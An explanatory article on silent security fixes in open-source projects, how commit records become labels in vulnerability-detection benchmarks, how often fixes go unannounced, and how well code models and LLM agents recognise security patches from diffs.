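# Silent security fixes and the benchmarks for AI vulnerability detectors

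## What is a silent security fix, and how do commits become benchmark labels?

A silent security fix is a change to a program's source code that repairs a security flaw without any public notice that it does so. Users who don't know that an update fixes a security flaw may put off installing it. Silent fixes also complicate research on vulnerability detectors, the tools (many of them now language models) that search code for security flaws. Researchers test detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of code in which each item is labeled with an answer. Many of these answers come from public records of past repairs, so when a repair wasn't recorded, the answer may be wrong or the item may be missing.

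### Commits and public records

Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository, which stores the earlier versions of every file. A developer changes the code by making a commit and attaches a commit message, a free-text note that can be two words or several paragraphs long. The diff shows the change line by line, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. In a public project, anyone can read the code, messages and diffs as soon as the developer publishes them.

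Take an invented image library. Its function `read_title` copies a title from a picture file into a space of 64 bytes, and nothing checks that the title fits. A file with a longer title overwrites the neighbouring memory, which an attacker may be able to turn into control of the program. A developer notices, adds one line, and commits it with the message "fix length handling":

```diff
  void read_title(const char *src, size_t len) {
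      char title[64];
+     if (len > sizeof(title)) return;
      memcpy(title, src, len);
      ...
  }
```

This is a vulnerability-fixing commit, a term for any commit that repairs a security flaw, announced or not.

Announcements go through a separate system. An advisory is a public notice that a version of some software has a security flaw. Many advisories cite a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an identifier that refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. Each CVE record also includes a brief description and references to reports and advisories, according to the program's *About CVE Records*. The catalogue covers publicly disclosed flaws, with one record for each, according to *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, so a flaw that nobody reports gets no record.

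Vulnerability databases collect these records. The two that matter most for benchmarks are the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and OSV, which concentrates on open-source software. Neither reliably links a record to the commit that fixed the flaw. *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) found such links in only 10.7% of 557,427 OSV records and 9.3% of 324,423 NVD records. Part of the reason is that the NVD also covers closed software that has no public commits. Islam and Zacchiroli also warn that some links may point to the commit that introduced the flaw.

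### Three meanings of "silent"

Writers use "silent" for three different situations, and the invented commit can illustrate each. First, its message doesn't mention security, so anyone skimming the project's history sees an ordinary bug fix. Second, if nobody ever requests a CVE or publishes an advisory, the fix is also silent in the public record, even if the commit message says "fix buffer overflow". Third, the project may publish an advisory three weeks after the commit. In that case the fix is silent only during those three weeks, when an attacker who reads diffs could know more than the library's users do.

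That interval varies widely. *VFFINDER* (Nguyen, Vu and Vo, 2023) gives four days for Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library, and two months for a 2018 flaw in the web framework Apache Struts. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 25 days between the release of a patch and its advisory. Developers often pair bare commit messages with late advisories on purpose. Under coordinated disclosure, they hold back news of a flaw until users can protect themselves, so they should keep security wording out of commit messages until the announcement (Nguyen, Vu and Vo, 2023).

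The fix for a publicly announced flaw can also have an uninformative commit message. Islam and Zacchiroli collected 50,673 commit messages by following links from published vulnerability records, so every flaw behind them had been announced. They still found the messages, in general, too uninformative for deciding which patches are urgent. *PatchSeeker* (2025), a paper on matching NVD records to their fixes, gives an example of an unhelpful message from the automation server Jenkins, which reads in full "[SECURITY-3037]". Readers can tell that the commit involves security, but they have to open the project's issue tracker to learn what the flaw was.

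Studies mix these senses, sometimes within a few pages. Loose and colleagues first define silent patches as those that never receive a public advisory, then later describe them as patches whose messages typically lack security cues. Nguyen and colleagues use the often-repeated figure that one in four open-source projects fixes flaws silently to refer to projects that disclose to no official repository, while *PatchSeeker* uses it to support a point about uninformative messages. "Silent fix" is best kept as the broad term for a commit with a gap in either its message or the advisories. But the gaps affect a benchmark differently, because a keyword search misses a fix with a bare message, a database search misses one with no advisory, and a late advisory matters only if the data was collected before it appeared.

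### From commit to label

Croft, Xie and Babar (2021), in *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, reviewed 61 studies and described how developers' records usually become labels. Researchers find reports of vulnerabilities, extract the code changes that fixed them, and trace those changes to particular files or functions, and each step can introduce errors.

Loose and colleagues distinguish three ways of finding the commits. Some dataset builders match patterns, often in the commit message. Others follow links from advisories and bug trackers, and a smaller group runs tools or trained models over the code. The builders of most large datasets then label the old version of every function that a commit changed as vulnerable, and the new version and all unchanged functions as safe. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes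 this rule.

If the developer of the image library had written "fix buffer overflow in read_title" and obtained a CVE, the rule would work well. The old `read_title` would go into the dataset as vulnerable and the repaired one as safe. But if the message is "fix length handling" and there is no CVE, searching commit messages for security words won't find the commit, and neither will going through the CVE database. One of three things can then happen to the old function.

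The flawed `read_title` may end up labelled safe. Suppose someone had repaired a different, properly announced flaw in the same file a month earlier. A researcher finds that earlier commit and labels the functions it didn't change as safe, including `read_title`. The flaw in `read_title` is now a hidden vulnerability, a real flaw in code that a dataset labels as safe. The same can happen when researchers take a whole release and treat all code without a reported flaw as safe. Croft and colleagues observe that nobody has confirmed such code to be free of flaws, so "unlabelled" might be a better word for it.

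Alternatively, the function may be missing from the dataset, because a dataset built around known fixes excludes any file that no known fix touches. Functions can also be left out deliberately. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) starts from flaws found by Google's automated testing service OSS-Fuzz, so it doesn't need advisories to identify them. It still discards a candidate if the message on its fix is uninformative or covers unrelated issues, and that first filter removed about half of the candidates. A fix with the message "Fix length handling" might well have been discarded. This filtering creates no false labels, but it skews the benchmark towards well-documented fixes.

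Finally, the label can change if, years later, a security researcher finds the overflow in the old release and obtains a CVE that links to the commit. Datasets built after that will label the old `read_title` vulnerable, while earlier ones will still list it as safe unless they are updated. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) gives CVEfixes as an example of a dataset that can be updated. Its automated pipeline had collected CVEs up to July 2024 at the time of the review.

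The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. A tangled commit mixes a security repair with unrelated changes. If the developer had announced the fix and tidied up a neighbouring function in the same commit, the rule would have labelled that harmless function vulnerable. Errors like this are so common that hand checks of several popular datasets confirmed fewer than half of the "vulnerable" labels. Ding and colleagues therefore built the PrimeVul dataset with stricter rules. They label a function vulnerable if it is the only one a security commit changed, if the NVD description names it, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. These rules make the "vulnerable" labels much more reliable, but they cannot catch silent fixes because they apply only to commits that someone has already identified as security-related.

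### Four kinds of test

In the most common test, a detector classifies a piece of code, often a single function, as vulnerable or safe. Of the 227 studies Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed, 156 used this yes-or-no form. PrimeVul is one such test, with 6,968 functions labelled vulnerable and 228,800 labelled safe. In such tests, answers are scored against the labels, which depend on someone having recognised a past commit as a security fix. If the old `read_title` is labelled safe, a detector that flags it is marked wrong.

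Other tests require the detector to decide whether a commit fixes a security flaw, given the diff and sometimes the commit message. Loose and colleagues merged 20 datasets of this kind into a collection of more than 180,000 commits. The collection labels known vulnerability-fixing commits as security fixes and treats the rest as ordinary changes. The definition of a fix can itself make the label depend on whether the flaw is public. *Favia* (2026), which presents an agent for this task, defines a patch commit as a change that resolves a known vulnerability, typically one with an advisory such as a CVE. Read strictly, this definition excludes a commit like "fix length handling" until someone makes the flaw known.

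A third type of benchmark tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw. In *CyberGym* (2025), an agent (a language model that can use tools over many steps) receives a description of the flaw and the code from before the fix. It must produce a proof-of-concept input, which triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program. For the image library, this would be a picture file with an overlong title. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) notes that CyberGym's tasks come from OSS-Fuzz and from ARVO, a packaged collection of OSS-Fuzz flaws.

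OSS-Fuzz finds flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random and unusual inputs. It builds the program with a sanitizer, a compiled-in check that stops the program and reports an error when it misuses memory. Ground truth therefore comes from how the program behaves when it runs. The usual scoring rule is a differential check, which counts an input if it crashes the version before the fix but not the version after it. Commit history still matters because it supplies these two versions and so determines the reference bug, the flaw the task was built around. *CyberGym* reports that some of the agents' inputs trigger a different flaw from the reference bug described in the task.

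In the most open test, Shi and colleagues give the agent a codebase and the means to build it, but no description of a flaw. The agent must find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Their benchmark has 920 such tasks from 139 projects. They check that the agent's input crashes the original program, that its patch stops the crash, and that the program's normal functions still pass their tests. An agent that passes these checks succeeds, whichever flaw it found. A further, diagnostic check runs the original proof-of-concept input on the patched program to see whether the agent repaired the reference bug or another one. An agent that found and repaired the overflow in `read_title` would get credit even if no advisory had mentioned it. However, the benchmark covers a narrower range of flaws, because errors of logic or access control don't trigger a sanitizer.

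Both agent benchmarks use past flaws, so a model's training data may include a test item or its answer. Researchers call this contamination.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Agent benchmarks usually report the share of tasks solved. They contain no items labelled safe, so they need no count of false alarms. Tests that classify functions or commits do. Suppose a test has 200 functions labelled vulnerable and 10,000 labelled safe, and a detector gives these results (the numbers are invented):

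| | Labelled vulnerable | Labelled safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 120 true positives | 300 false positives |
| Not flagged | 80 false negatives | 9,700 true negatives |

Precision is the share of flagged items whose label is "vulnerable", here 120 of 420, or 29%. Recall is the share of labelled flaws that the detector flagged, 120 of 200, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.39. The false positive rate is the share of items labelled safe that the detector flagged, 300 of 10,000, or 3%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that match the labels, is 96%, but a program that answered "safe" every time would score 98%.

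In this test, a false positive rate of 3% means five false alarms for every two real finds. Ding and colleagues argue that F1 hides this problem, and they propose measuring the miss rate at a fixed false positive rate. Most trained detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the tester. The tester raises the threshold until the detector flags at most a set share of the safe items, commonly 0.5%, and then reports the share of labelled flaws that it misses. In the example, the 0.5% limit allows 50 false positives. If only 30 of the 200 labelled flaws still reach the threshold, the miss rate is 85%.

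The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. In tests by Ding and colleagues on the older dataset BigVul, CodeBERT, a small model for code, reached an F1 of 63% but missed 82% of the labelled flaws at the 0.5% limit. The measure with the 0.5% limit requires a score with an adjustable threshold, so Loose and colleagues could report only F1 when they prompted a large model for yes-or-no answers.

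Wrong "safe" labels also matter more under a strict limit on false positives. When a detector correctly flags a vulnerability that was labeled "safe", it uses up one of its 50 permitted false positives.

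## How common are silent fixes, and why do developers make them?

Estimates of how often developers fix flaws silently range from about 15% to almost 99%. Much of the spread comes from the three meanings of "silent". Researchers can get different rates for the same project depending on whether they look for bare commit messages, missing CVEs or late advisories.

### Fixes with bare commit messages

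Sawadogo, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Catch Security Patches*, collected commits that fixed publicly reported flaws in three widely used C projects, up to July 2018. They compared the commit messages with a list of about fifty security terms, such as "CVE", "overflow", "attack" and "password". None of the terms appeared in the messages for 15.21% of the fixes to Wireshark, a network analyser, 37.19% of those to the Linux kernel and 98.78% of those to OpenSSL, an encryption library.

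In the paper's data, 1,159 of 2,879 commit messages for security fixes (40%) contain no security term. That includes 520 of 1,398 for Linux, 150 of 986 for Wireshark and 489 of 495 for OpenSSL. These figures use the totals in the paper's text. A table swaps the Linux and Wireshark totals, but the text is probably right because only its totals turn the paper's percentages into whole numbers of commits.

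The list of terms is crude. Sawadogo and colleagues took it from earlier work on bug reports, and it doesn't include "use after free" or "out of bounds", two common names for dangerous memory errors. A message that names one of these errors can therefore count as silent, although a security specialist would recognise it at once. Conversely, a message about the layout of a password field would count as mentioning security. All of the flaws had been publicly reported, so the percentages apply only to messages and don't cover fixes that never got an advisory.

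### Fixes with no CVE or advisory

These are harder to count because researchers need another way to find them. Analysts at security companies look for them in release notes, bug trackers and commits, and add them to the companies' own databases. *Open or Sneaky?* (Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams, 2021) found that 25.9% of 4,377 advisories from the database of Snyk, a security company, had no CVE. *Open Source Components Vulnerability Information Sources & Vulnerability Likelihood* (Wysopal, 2018) reported that 31% of the vulnerabilities tracked by Veracode, another security company, were not in the NVD.

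A flaw can be missing from the NVD and still have a CVE. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Identification on Data in the Wild* (Irsan, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 624 flaws in Java projects used by the software company SAP. In 2019, 12% of them were not in the NVD, but only 29, about 5%, had no CVE.

Somebody had written up each of these flaws, so none was secret. Chainguard's *Vulnerability fixes in plain sight* analyzed release notes from more than 600 open-source projects. It found over 100 security fixes that had no CVE, although the developers had described these publicly too. Snyk, Veracode and Chainguard all sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the gaps in free databases.

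Estimates are much higher when researchers read commits directly. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2021), in *SPI*, used keywords to filter 344,519 commits from four C projects, and four security researchers sorted the remaining 40,000 or so by hand. They judged about half of these to be security fixes, while the collection held only 1,045 fixes linked to CVEs. But the researchers spent 600 hours in total, less than a minute per commit, and they defined security fixes broadly. One of their examples adds a null pointer check to a Linux wireless driver, which many developers would regard as an ordinary crash fix.

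Zhou and colleagues use another comparison to argue that developers fix many flaws silently, but it doesn't support that conclusion. They compare the about 7.6 million security alerts that GitHub users resolved in 2019 with that year's 12,174 CVEs. GitHub sends an alert when a project depends on a package with a known flaw, so a single CVE in a popular package can set off thousands of alerts.

Most of these methods would miss a fix that has no CVE and a commit message like "fix length handling". Even the main set of "unreported" fixes that Irsan and colleagues use, 784 commits from Java projects, came from a search for security terms in commit messages, so it includes only fixes whose messages contain such terms.

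*Silent but Deadly* (Barber, 2026), a conference talk from September, comes closer to counting fixes that are silent in both ways. Barber's tool uses a language model to compare two versions of a package, describe any flaw that the newer one repairs, and check whether anyone disclosed it. The tool found undisclosed security fixes in roughly one in six updates to popular packages, including a fix that the developers had described as a performance improvement. The one-in-six figure is a share of updates, each of which can contain hundreds of commits, and it depends on how often the model mistakes an ordinary change for a security fix.

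Irsan and colleagues found that unreported fixes differ from reported ones in the wording of their commit messages, the types of flaw they address and the make-up of their code changes, enough to make the two groups easy to tell apart. Researchers therefore can't study reported fixes and assume that unreported ones are similar.

### Fixes with late advisories

The delay between a fix and the CVE's publication is easier to measure because both dates are on record. *PoCEvolve* (2026), a paper on generating proof-of-concept inputs from security patches, covers 26,803 CVEs with a fix on GitHub. Developers had committed 97.1% of these fixes before the CVE was published. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147, so a minority of flaws must have had very long delays.

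Imtiaz and colleagues measured the delay from a later point, the release of a package version containing the fix. Snyk or the NVD published an advisory a median of 25 days after that release. The median release came less than four days after the fix, so users could already install the repaired version for most of the silent period. But only 61.5% of the releases had a release note that documented the security fix, so many users had little reason to hurry.

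A 2017 study of 3,094 CVEs found that developers had committed nearly 70% of the fixes before disclosure. It dated disclosure by the earliest public page about each flaw, which appeared a median of 27 days before the CVE was published. Zhou and colleagues cite this study when they write that developers patch almost 70% of open-source flaws before vulnerability databases report them, but the share would have been higher if the study had used the databases' dates. This may partly explain why *PoCEvolve*, which uses the CVE's publication date, reports a share of 97.1%.

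Developers sometimes leave a long gap between a fix and its CVE on purpose. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of isolated environments that run AI-written code, classifies each environment by its disclosure practice. gVisor's developers release a fix first and the CVE follows later, so users who update automatically are safe before attackers read any announcement. In other projects, a researcher publishes the flaw before the developers have a fix. A gap of zero days can therefore reflect either a well-planned joint announcement or an emergency repair.

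### Where the 25% and the 50% come from

The often-repeated claim that 25% of open-source projects fix flaws silently rests on weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues cite Snyk's *The State Of Open Source Security Report 2019* (2019) for it, and a later version of the paper by Sawadogo and colleagues. Sawadogo and colleagues cite Snyk's 2017 report for the 25% figure and for the claim that only 9% of maintainers request a CVE after releasing a fix.

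Kadlec (2017), who announced the 2017 report on Snyk's blog, lists a survey of more than 500 open-source users and maintainers among the report's sources. The 25% is therefore probably a share of survey answers that later papers present as a share of projects. Snyk also treats another result of the survey as a share of projects. In *What do open source maintainers know about security?* (2017), the company reports that 43.7% of maintainers said they had never audited their code, and extrapolates that nearly half of the projects people use have never had an audit. Even if 25% of projects did fix flaws silently, 25% of fixes wouldn't necessarily be silent, because a few large projects may produce most of the fixes.

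Barber also says in the talk that "up to 50%" of security fixes in open-source repositories have no CVE, no advisory and no changelog entry, and credits two studies. The first, the 2017 study behind the 70% figure, can't support this claim because it found its fixes through CVE records. It reports that over half of the flaws had a fix more than a week before disclosure, but those flaws were eventually disclosed. The second is *What Lies Beneath*, which the bibliography dblp lists as a study of silent fixes in open-source software by Dong and colleagues. Any measurement behind the 50% would have to come from that study. "Up to" also suggests a maximum, perhaps for one project or one sample, so 50% is a poor estimate of the typical rate.

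### Why the figures can't be averaged

| Figure | Share of what? | What was missing or late? | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 37% and 99% (Sawadogo and colleagues) | Known security fixes in three projects | Security terms in the message | Count |
| 25.9% (Imtiaz and colleagues) | Advisories in Snyk's database | CVE | Count |
| One in six (Barber) | Updates to popular packages | Any disclosure | Language model's judgement |
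| 97.1% (*PoCEvolve*) | CVEs with a fix on GitHub | CVE not yet published at the time of the fix | Count |
| Almost 70% (Zhou and colleagues) | CVEs in open-source projects | Disclosure not yet made at the time of the fix | Citation of a count |
| 25% (Nguyen and colleagues) | Projects, or perhaps maintainers | Any official disclosure | Citation, probably of a survey |
| Up to 50% (Barber) | Security fixes | CVE, advisory and changelog entry | Citation |

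These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because some count commits and others count advisories, updates or projects. Adding them could count the same fix twice, since a fix can have both a bare commit message and a late advisory.

Averages mislead even within one study. The three percentages from Sawadogo and colleagues have a mean of 50%, while the pooled share is 40%, and neither is close to the rate in OpenSSL or Wireshark. A benchmark builder needs the figure that matches how the data was collected. For a dataset built from CVE records, that is the share of fixes that never get a CVE, which researchers know least about.

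### Why developers keep quiet

Some developers fix vulnerabilities silently to protect users, in line with coordinated disclosure, but they can't hide the commit itself. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011) showed how little this silence could achieve for Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla restricted access to its reports of security bugs, but its commit messages still linked to them, so a link to a locked report revealed a security fix. An outsider could use these links to identify security patches immediately on 260 of 300 days of Firefox 3 development.

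Mozilla responded by describing its patches more obscurely. Imtiaz and colleagues instead recommend that developers prepare security fixes in a private copy of the repository. Developers can then publish the code, the new version and the advisory together, so attackers don't see the fix before users can install it.

Other developers never get round to announcing the fix. To obtain a CVE, they usually have to contact an organisation authorised to assign one, describe the flaw and work out which versions it affects. Zhou and colleagues give lack of time as one reason for silence, along with a failure to realise how important the patch is. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers. PR Newswire's *Open source vulnerabilities soar an additional 40 percent in 2017* (2017) reports a survey in which 79.5% of maintainers had no public disclosure policy.

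Skipping the announcement may also slow the repair. Sawadogo and colleagues compared 1,000 Linux commits that cited a CVE with 1,000 that didn't, and found that maintainers accepted those with a CVE a median of 15 hours sooner. OpenSSL's developers released a new version on average seven days after a security patch, compared with about twenty days after other patches. These comparisons don't prove that labeling the fixes sped them up, since the flaws with a CVE may have been more urgent.

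A developer may also fix a flaw without realising it matters for security. Someone who adds a length check after seeing a crash won't write about attackers if they never think of them. In Snyk's 2017 survey, only 16.8% of maintainers rated their security expertise as high, while 56% chose "medium" and 26% "low". Asking developers to disclose more would do little in these cases, because they don't know they have anything to disclose.

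Finally, some projects treat security bugs as ordinary bugs on principle. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, has long argued for this approach. Developers who follow it write plain technical commit messages even when they understand the security risk.

Since February 2024, however, the kernel project has assigned its own CVEs. According to its documentation, almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and developers often can't tell whether a bug is exploitable when they fix it. As a precaution, the assignment team therefore gives CVEs even to fixes that may turn out to have no security relevance.

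This policy reduces the number of kernel fixes with no CVE, but a dataset builder who treats every kernel CVE as proof of a vulnerability will label some code vulnerable that nobody has shown to be exploitable. The policy also makes older and newer kernel data hard to compare, because a fix that would have gone without a CVE in 2018, when Sawadogo and colleagues collected their commits, might well receive one today.

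### Pressure on quiet fixing in 2026

Silent fixes give users time to update only if attackers don't work out what a commit repairs. Language models have made this much easier to work out. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, wrote in July 2026 that the time between a fix and someone else's reconstruction of the flaw was shrinking quickly. AI also helps maintainers understand reports and write patches faster, but users remain exposed until they install the patches.

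Barber argues that maintainers can therefore no longer rely on quiet fixes and must publish advisories. The argument is strongest against never disclosing a flaw. Without a CVE, tools that check a company's software for known vulnerabilities will report the old version as clean, while an attacker with a language model can study the change. The argument is weaker against briefly withholding an advisory until the repaired version is available, because an early advisory would also alert attackers who hadn't noticed the commit. But a 25-day delay after the release is hard to defend if, as Barber claims, attackers need only minutes.

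AI is also adding to the work that makes maintainers skip announcements. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes the first six weeks of a project in which the AI company Anthropic and its partners used Anthropic's Mythos model to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. They reported 23,019 in more than 1,000 projects, including 6,202 that they rated, or suspected to be, high or critical in severity. By then, people had confirmed more than 1,500 of these serious flaws, but developers had patched only about 100.

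Maintainers who receive dozens of such reports may prefer to fix the flaws together and publish one advisory for the batch. The CVE Program's principle of one record per flaw would still call for separate CVEs. If a maintainer requested only one, users would know to update, but most of the commits would have no CVE of their own, so a dataset built from CVE records could miss those fixes.

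## Can silent fixes be recognised from the code change alone?

A program that reliably recognised silent fixes would let dataset builders repair their labels automatically. They would run it over a project's history, and if it flagged the commit "fix length handling", they would change the label of the old `read_title` from safe to vulnerable. That commit message gives almost no help, so the program has to work from the diff or the surrounding code. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a detector for silent fixes must not use commit messages or issue reports, because developers who follow coordinated disclosure avoid mentioning security in either.

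Researchers have built detectors for two tasks. Some receive a commit and decide whether it fixes any vulnerability. Others also receive a known CVE and decide whether the commit fixes that flaw. A CVE description usually gives the type of error and often the affected file or function, which narrows the search considerably. Detectors that work without a CVE description have a harder task, but only they could find a flaw that nobody has reported.

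### Detectors that read only code

VulFixMiner, published in 2021, is an early example that later papers still use for comparison. It passes the lines that a commit adds and removes, file by file, through CodeBERT, which turns them into lists of numbers. It then combines these into one list for the whole commit and ranks commits by how likely they are to be security fixes. Because it treats a change as a sequence of text, it has no direct information about how the lines fit together in the program.

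VFFinder, the detector built by Nguyen and colleagues, adds that structure. It parses the code before and after the commit into syntax trees, which show how each statement is built from smaller parts. It merges the two trees into one graph and marks every part as added, deleted or unchanged. If a developer replaces `BUF_SIZE` with `2*BUF_SIZE` in a comparison, the graph shows a new multiplication inside an existing comparison. A neural network then passes information between neighbouring parts of the graph, averages the result and classifies the commit.

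On 105 C and C++ projects kept out of the training data, VFFinder had a precision of 86% and a recall of 57%. Its F1 was 0.69, against 0.44 for VulFixMiner. VFFinder's recall rose from 24% to 93% as the number of changed lines grew. The repair to `read_title` adds a single line, so it is the kind of fix that VFFinder tends to miss.

In *FIXSEEKER*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build on the observation that many security fixes contain several hunks, or continuous blocks of changed lines. Of 11,900 fixes in six programming languages, over 70% had more than one hunk, and the hunks were related in 93% of the multi-hunk fixes they examined. For example, one changed function may call another, or the developer may have made the same correction in several places.

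One example in the Fixseeker paper is a fix to a Linux wireless driver. The first hunk checks that a station number is within bounds and makes the function return an error if it isn't. The second returns zero on success, and the third makes the calling function use the returned value. Earlier detectors process these hunks separately. Fixseeker links related hunks in a graph of the code before and after the commit, then classifies the graph.

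Its F1 averaged 0.84 on data in which half the commits were fixes. On data with 25 ordinary commits for every fix, its F1 was on average 32% higher than that of the best earlier methods. The links can't help with `read_title`, though, because that fix has only one hunk.

### Language models and agents

LLMDA, the system presented in *Just-in-Time Detection of Silent Security Patches* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), uses GPT-3.5 to write a short summary of each code change. A classifier then uses the diff, the summary, the developer's message and a fixed question about whether the patch is security-related. LLMDA receives no CVE, but its use of the developer's message fits poorly with the word "silent" in the paper's title. Even the diff in the paper's opening example of a silent patch contains the comment "Fix potential buffer overflow in TCP options".

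LLMDA reached an F1 of 78% on PatchDB, a large collection of C and C++ commits, and 58% on SPI-DB, which comes from the commits that Zhou and colleagues sorted by hand. Removing the summaries lowered F1 by only 1.5 points on PatchDB and 0.6 points on SPI-DB. As evidence of robustness, Tang and colleagues also report that LLMDA, when trained on PatchDB, reached an F1 of 70% on 13,962 commits from the video software FFmpeg. Flagging every commit would have given an F1 of 73%, because 8,000 of them were labelled as fixes.

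Other researchers prompt a language model to make the decision. *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM4VFD, which has a model work out the intention behind a change and compare it with past security fixes. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on PatchDB in three ways. The first used a prompt containing only the diff. The second added the commit message, the source of the record, and the CVE and type of weakness if the dataset listed them. The third used an agent that could call two tools, one for details of the diff and one for further information about the commit, but couldn't open the rest of the repository.

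The longer prompt nearly revealed some answers, since an ordinary commit has no CVE, yet it raised the average F1 by only about four points, to 56%. The agent had the fewest false positives but also the lowest F1, at 47%, apparently because it flagged fewer security fixes as well as fewer ordinary commits. False positive rates across all models and methods ranged from about 10% to 29%, far above the 0.5% limit. The newest model tested was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so current models may do better.

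*Favia* first uses an older program called PatchFinder to rank a project's commits by how well their messages and code match a known CVE, and keeps the top ten. An agent then examines each commit, given the CVE and the repository as it stood before that commit. It looks up the CVE, searches for the files involved, reads the relevant functions and decides whether the commit fixes the flaw. It has at most 20 steps.

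In one case, the CVE described an integer error in the update function of VLC, a media player. The candidate commit added a missing error check to an unrelated function that encodes XML. LLM4VFD and another language-model tool both called it a security fix, on the grounds that unchecked errors can lead to vulnerabilities. The agent searched for the update function, found that the commit was unrelated to it and correctly rejected the commit. But it could do this only because it had a CVE to compare the commit with. Someone looking for silent fixes would still need to find out whether the XML change fixed a different, unreported flaw.

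The agent's best F1 was 0.87 when the other candidates were random commits, but 0.56 when they were PatchFinder's ten best matches. In the harder test, it found 98% of the fixes among PatchFinder's matches, but only 39% of the commits it accepted were correct. PatchFinder had already dropped 776 of the 1,857 true fixes. A separate language model attributed 59% of the agent's errors in this test to superficial resemblance, such as shared keywords or file names, and 30% to misreading the CVE.

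| Method | Main input | Commit message? | Known CVE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulFixMiner | Added and removed lines | No | No |
| VFFinder (Nguyen and colleagues) | Syntax trees before and after | No | No |
| Fixseeker (Cheng and colleagues) | Graph of linked hunks | No | No |
| LLMDA (Tang and colleagues) | Diff and generated summary | Yes | No |
| Plain prompt (Han and colleagues) | Diff | No | No |
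| Longer prompt (Han and colleagues) | Diff | Yes | Yes, if listed |
| Agent (Han and colleagues) | Diff, with two tools | On request | Not in the prompt |
| Agent (*Favia*) | Diff and whole repository | Yes, for ranking | Yes |

The scores in these papers aren't comparable, even for the same detector. VulFixMiner found 42% of the fixes in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, but only 1% to 3% in *Favia*, which retrained it on a much larger dataset. VulFixMiner was designed to rank commits, so applying a yes-or-no cut-off may explain part of the gap.

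### How much of the score comes from the message

Loose and colleagues tested detectors under common conditions, training 270 models with 125 million to 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) using their merged collection of more than 180,000 commits from 20 datasets. To measure the influence of the commit message, they used nearly 89,000 C and C++ commits, of which 32% were labelled as fixes. They trained CodeBERT separately on full commits, on messages alone and on diffs alone, with the programmers' comments removed from the diffs.

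They also split the data in different ways. A random split puts commits from the same project into both the training and test data. A stricter split keeps all commits from a project and its copies in either the training or the test data, so the test uses only unseen projects. The table gives CodeBERT's results, with miss rates at a 0.5% false positive rate.

| Input | F1, random split | Miss rate, random split | F1, unseen projects | Miss rate, unseen projects |
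|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full commit | 0.88 | 39% | 0.76 | 69% |
| Message only | 0.86 | 47% | 0.77 | 67% |
| Code only | 0.64 | 85% | 0.53 | 99% |

On the random split, CodeBERT did almost as well with the commit message alone as with the full commit. It did far worse with the code alone, scoring 0.64. A much simpler program that only weighs how often words occur scored almost as high on the same diffs, at 0.62.

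Part of CodeBERT's code-only score also came from patterns specific to each project. The share of commits labelled as fixes varies widely between projects, so a model that recognises a project's coding style can use it to guess the label. That advantage disappears on unseen projects, where CodeBERT found only about 1% of fixes at the 0.5% limit.

A third split used older commits for training and newer ones for testing. CodeBERT's F1 on full commits fell to 0.58. Loose and colleagues mostly attribute such drops to the changing mix of projects in the merged data, so the result doesn't prove that security fixes themselves have changed over time.

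### Labels made from messages

The high scores from commit messages are partly circular, because the fixes in several of the 20 datasets were found by searching those messages for keywords or CVE numbers. A model trained on the messages can score well by learning the search terms.

Suppose a dataset builder finds security fixes by searching commit messages for "overflow". The builder labels the commit "fix buffer overflow in read_title" as a security fix, and a model that has learned to look for "overflow" is marked correct for flagging it. If the developer had written "fix length handling" instead, the builder might have labelled the same code change as ordinary. The model would then be marked correct for passing over it, although both the label and the answer would be wrong.

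A detector that relies on commit messages is therefore a poor tool for repairing labels. It would mostly recover fixes that a keyword search could already find, and the silent ones would stay labelled as ordinary commits.

Removing the commit message from the input stops a model from copying the search terms, but its labels still come from fixes that somebody identified. Loose and colleagues warn that a model that does well on CVE-linked fixes may not be able to find silent ones, which probably differ. Irsan and colleagues found that reported and unreported fixes are easy to tell apart, which supports this warning.

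### Larger models and more context

Larger models did better but still missed most of the fixes. Loose and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, and tested it on unseen projects using only fixes linked to CVEs, whose labels proved far more accurate in the team's own audit. It reached an F1 of 0.70 and missed 81% of the fixes at the 0.5% limit. Training it on the whole collection, including other programming languages, raised the F1 to 0.73 and reduced the share of missed fixes to 80%. Every code-only model they fine-tuned missed at least 80% of the fixes at this limit.

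The true miss rate may be somewhat lower, because silent fixes that a model correctly flags count against the 0.5% limit. Loose and colleagues therefore call their measure conservative.

They also prompted GLM-4.7, a 355-billion-parameter model, without training it for the task. Its F1 was 0.61 when it answered directly and 0.59 when it reasoned step by step first. They report no scores for the strongest commercial models, one of which repeatedly named the right CVE or commit from the diff alone.

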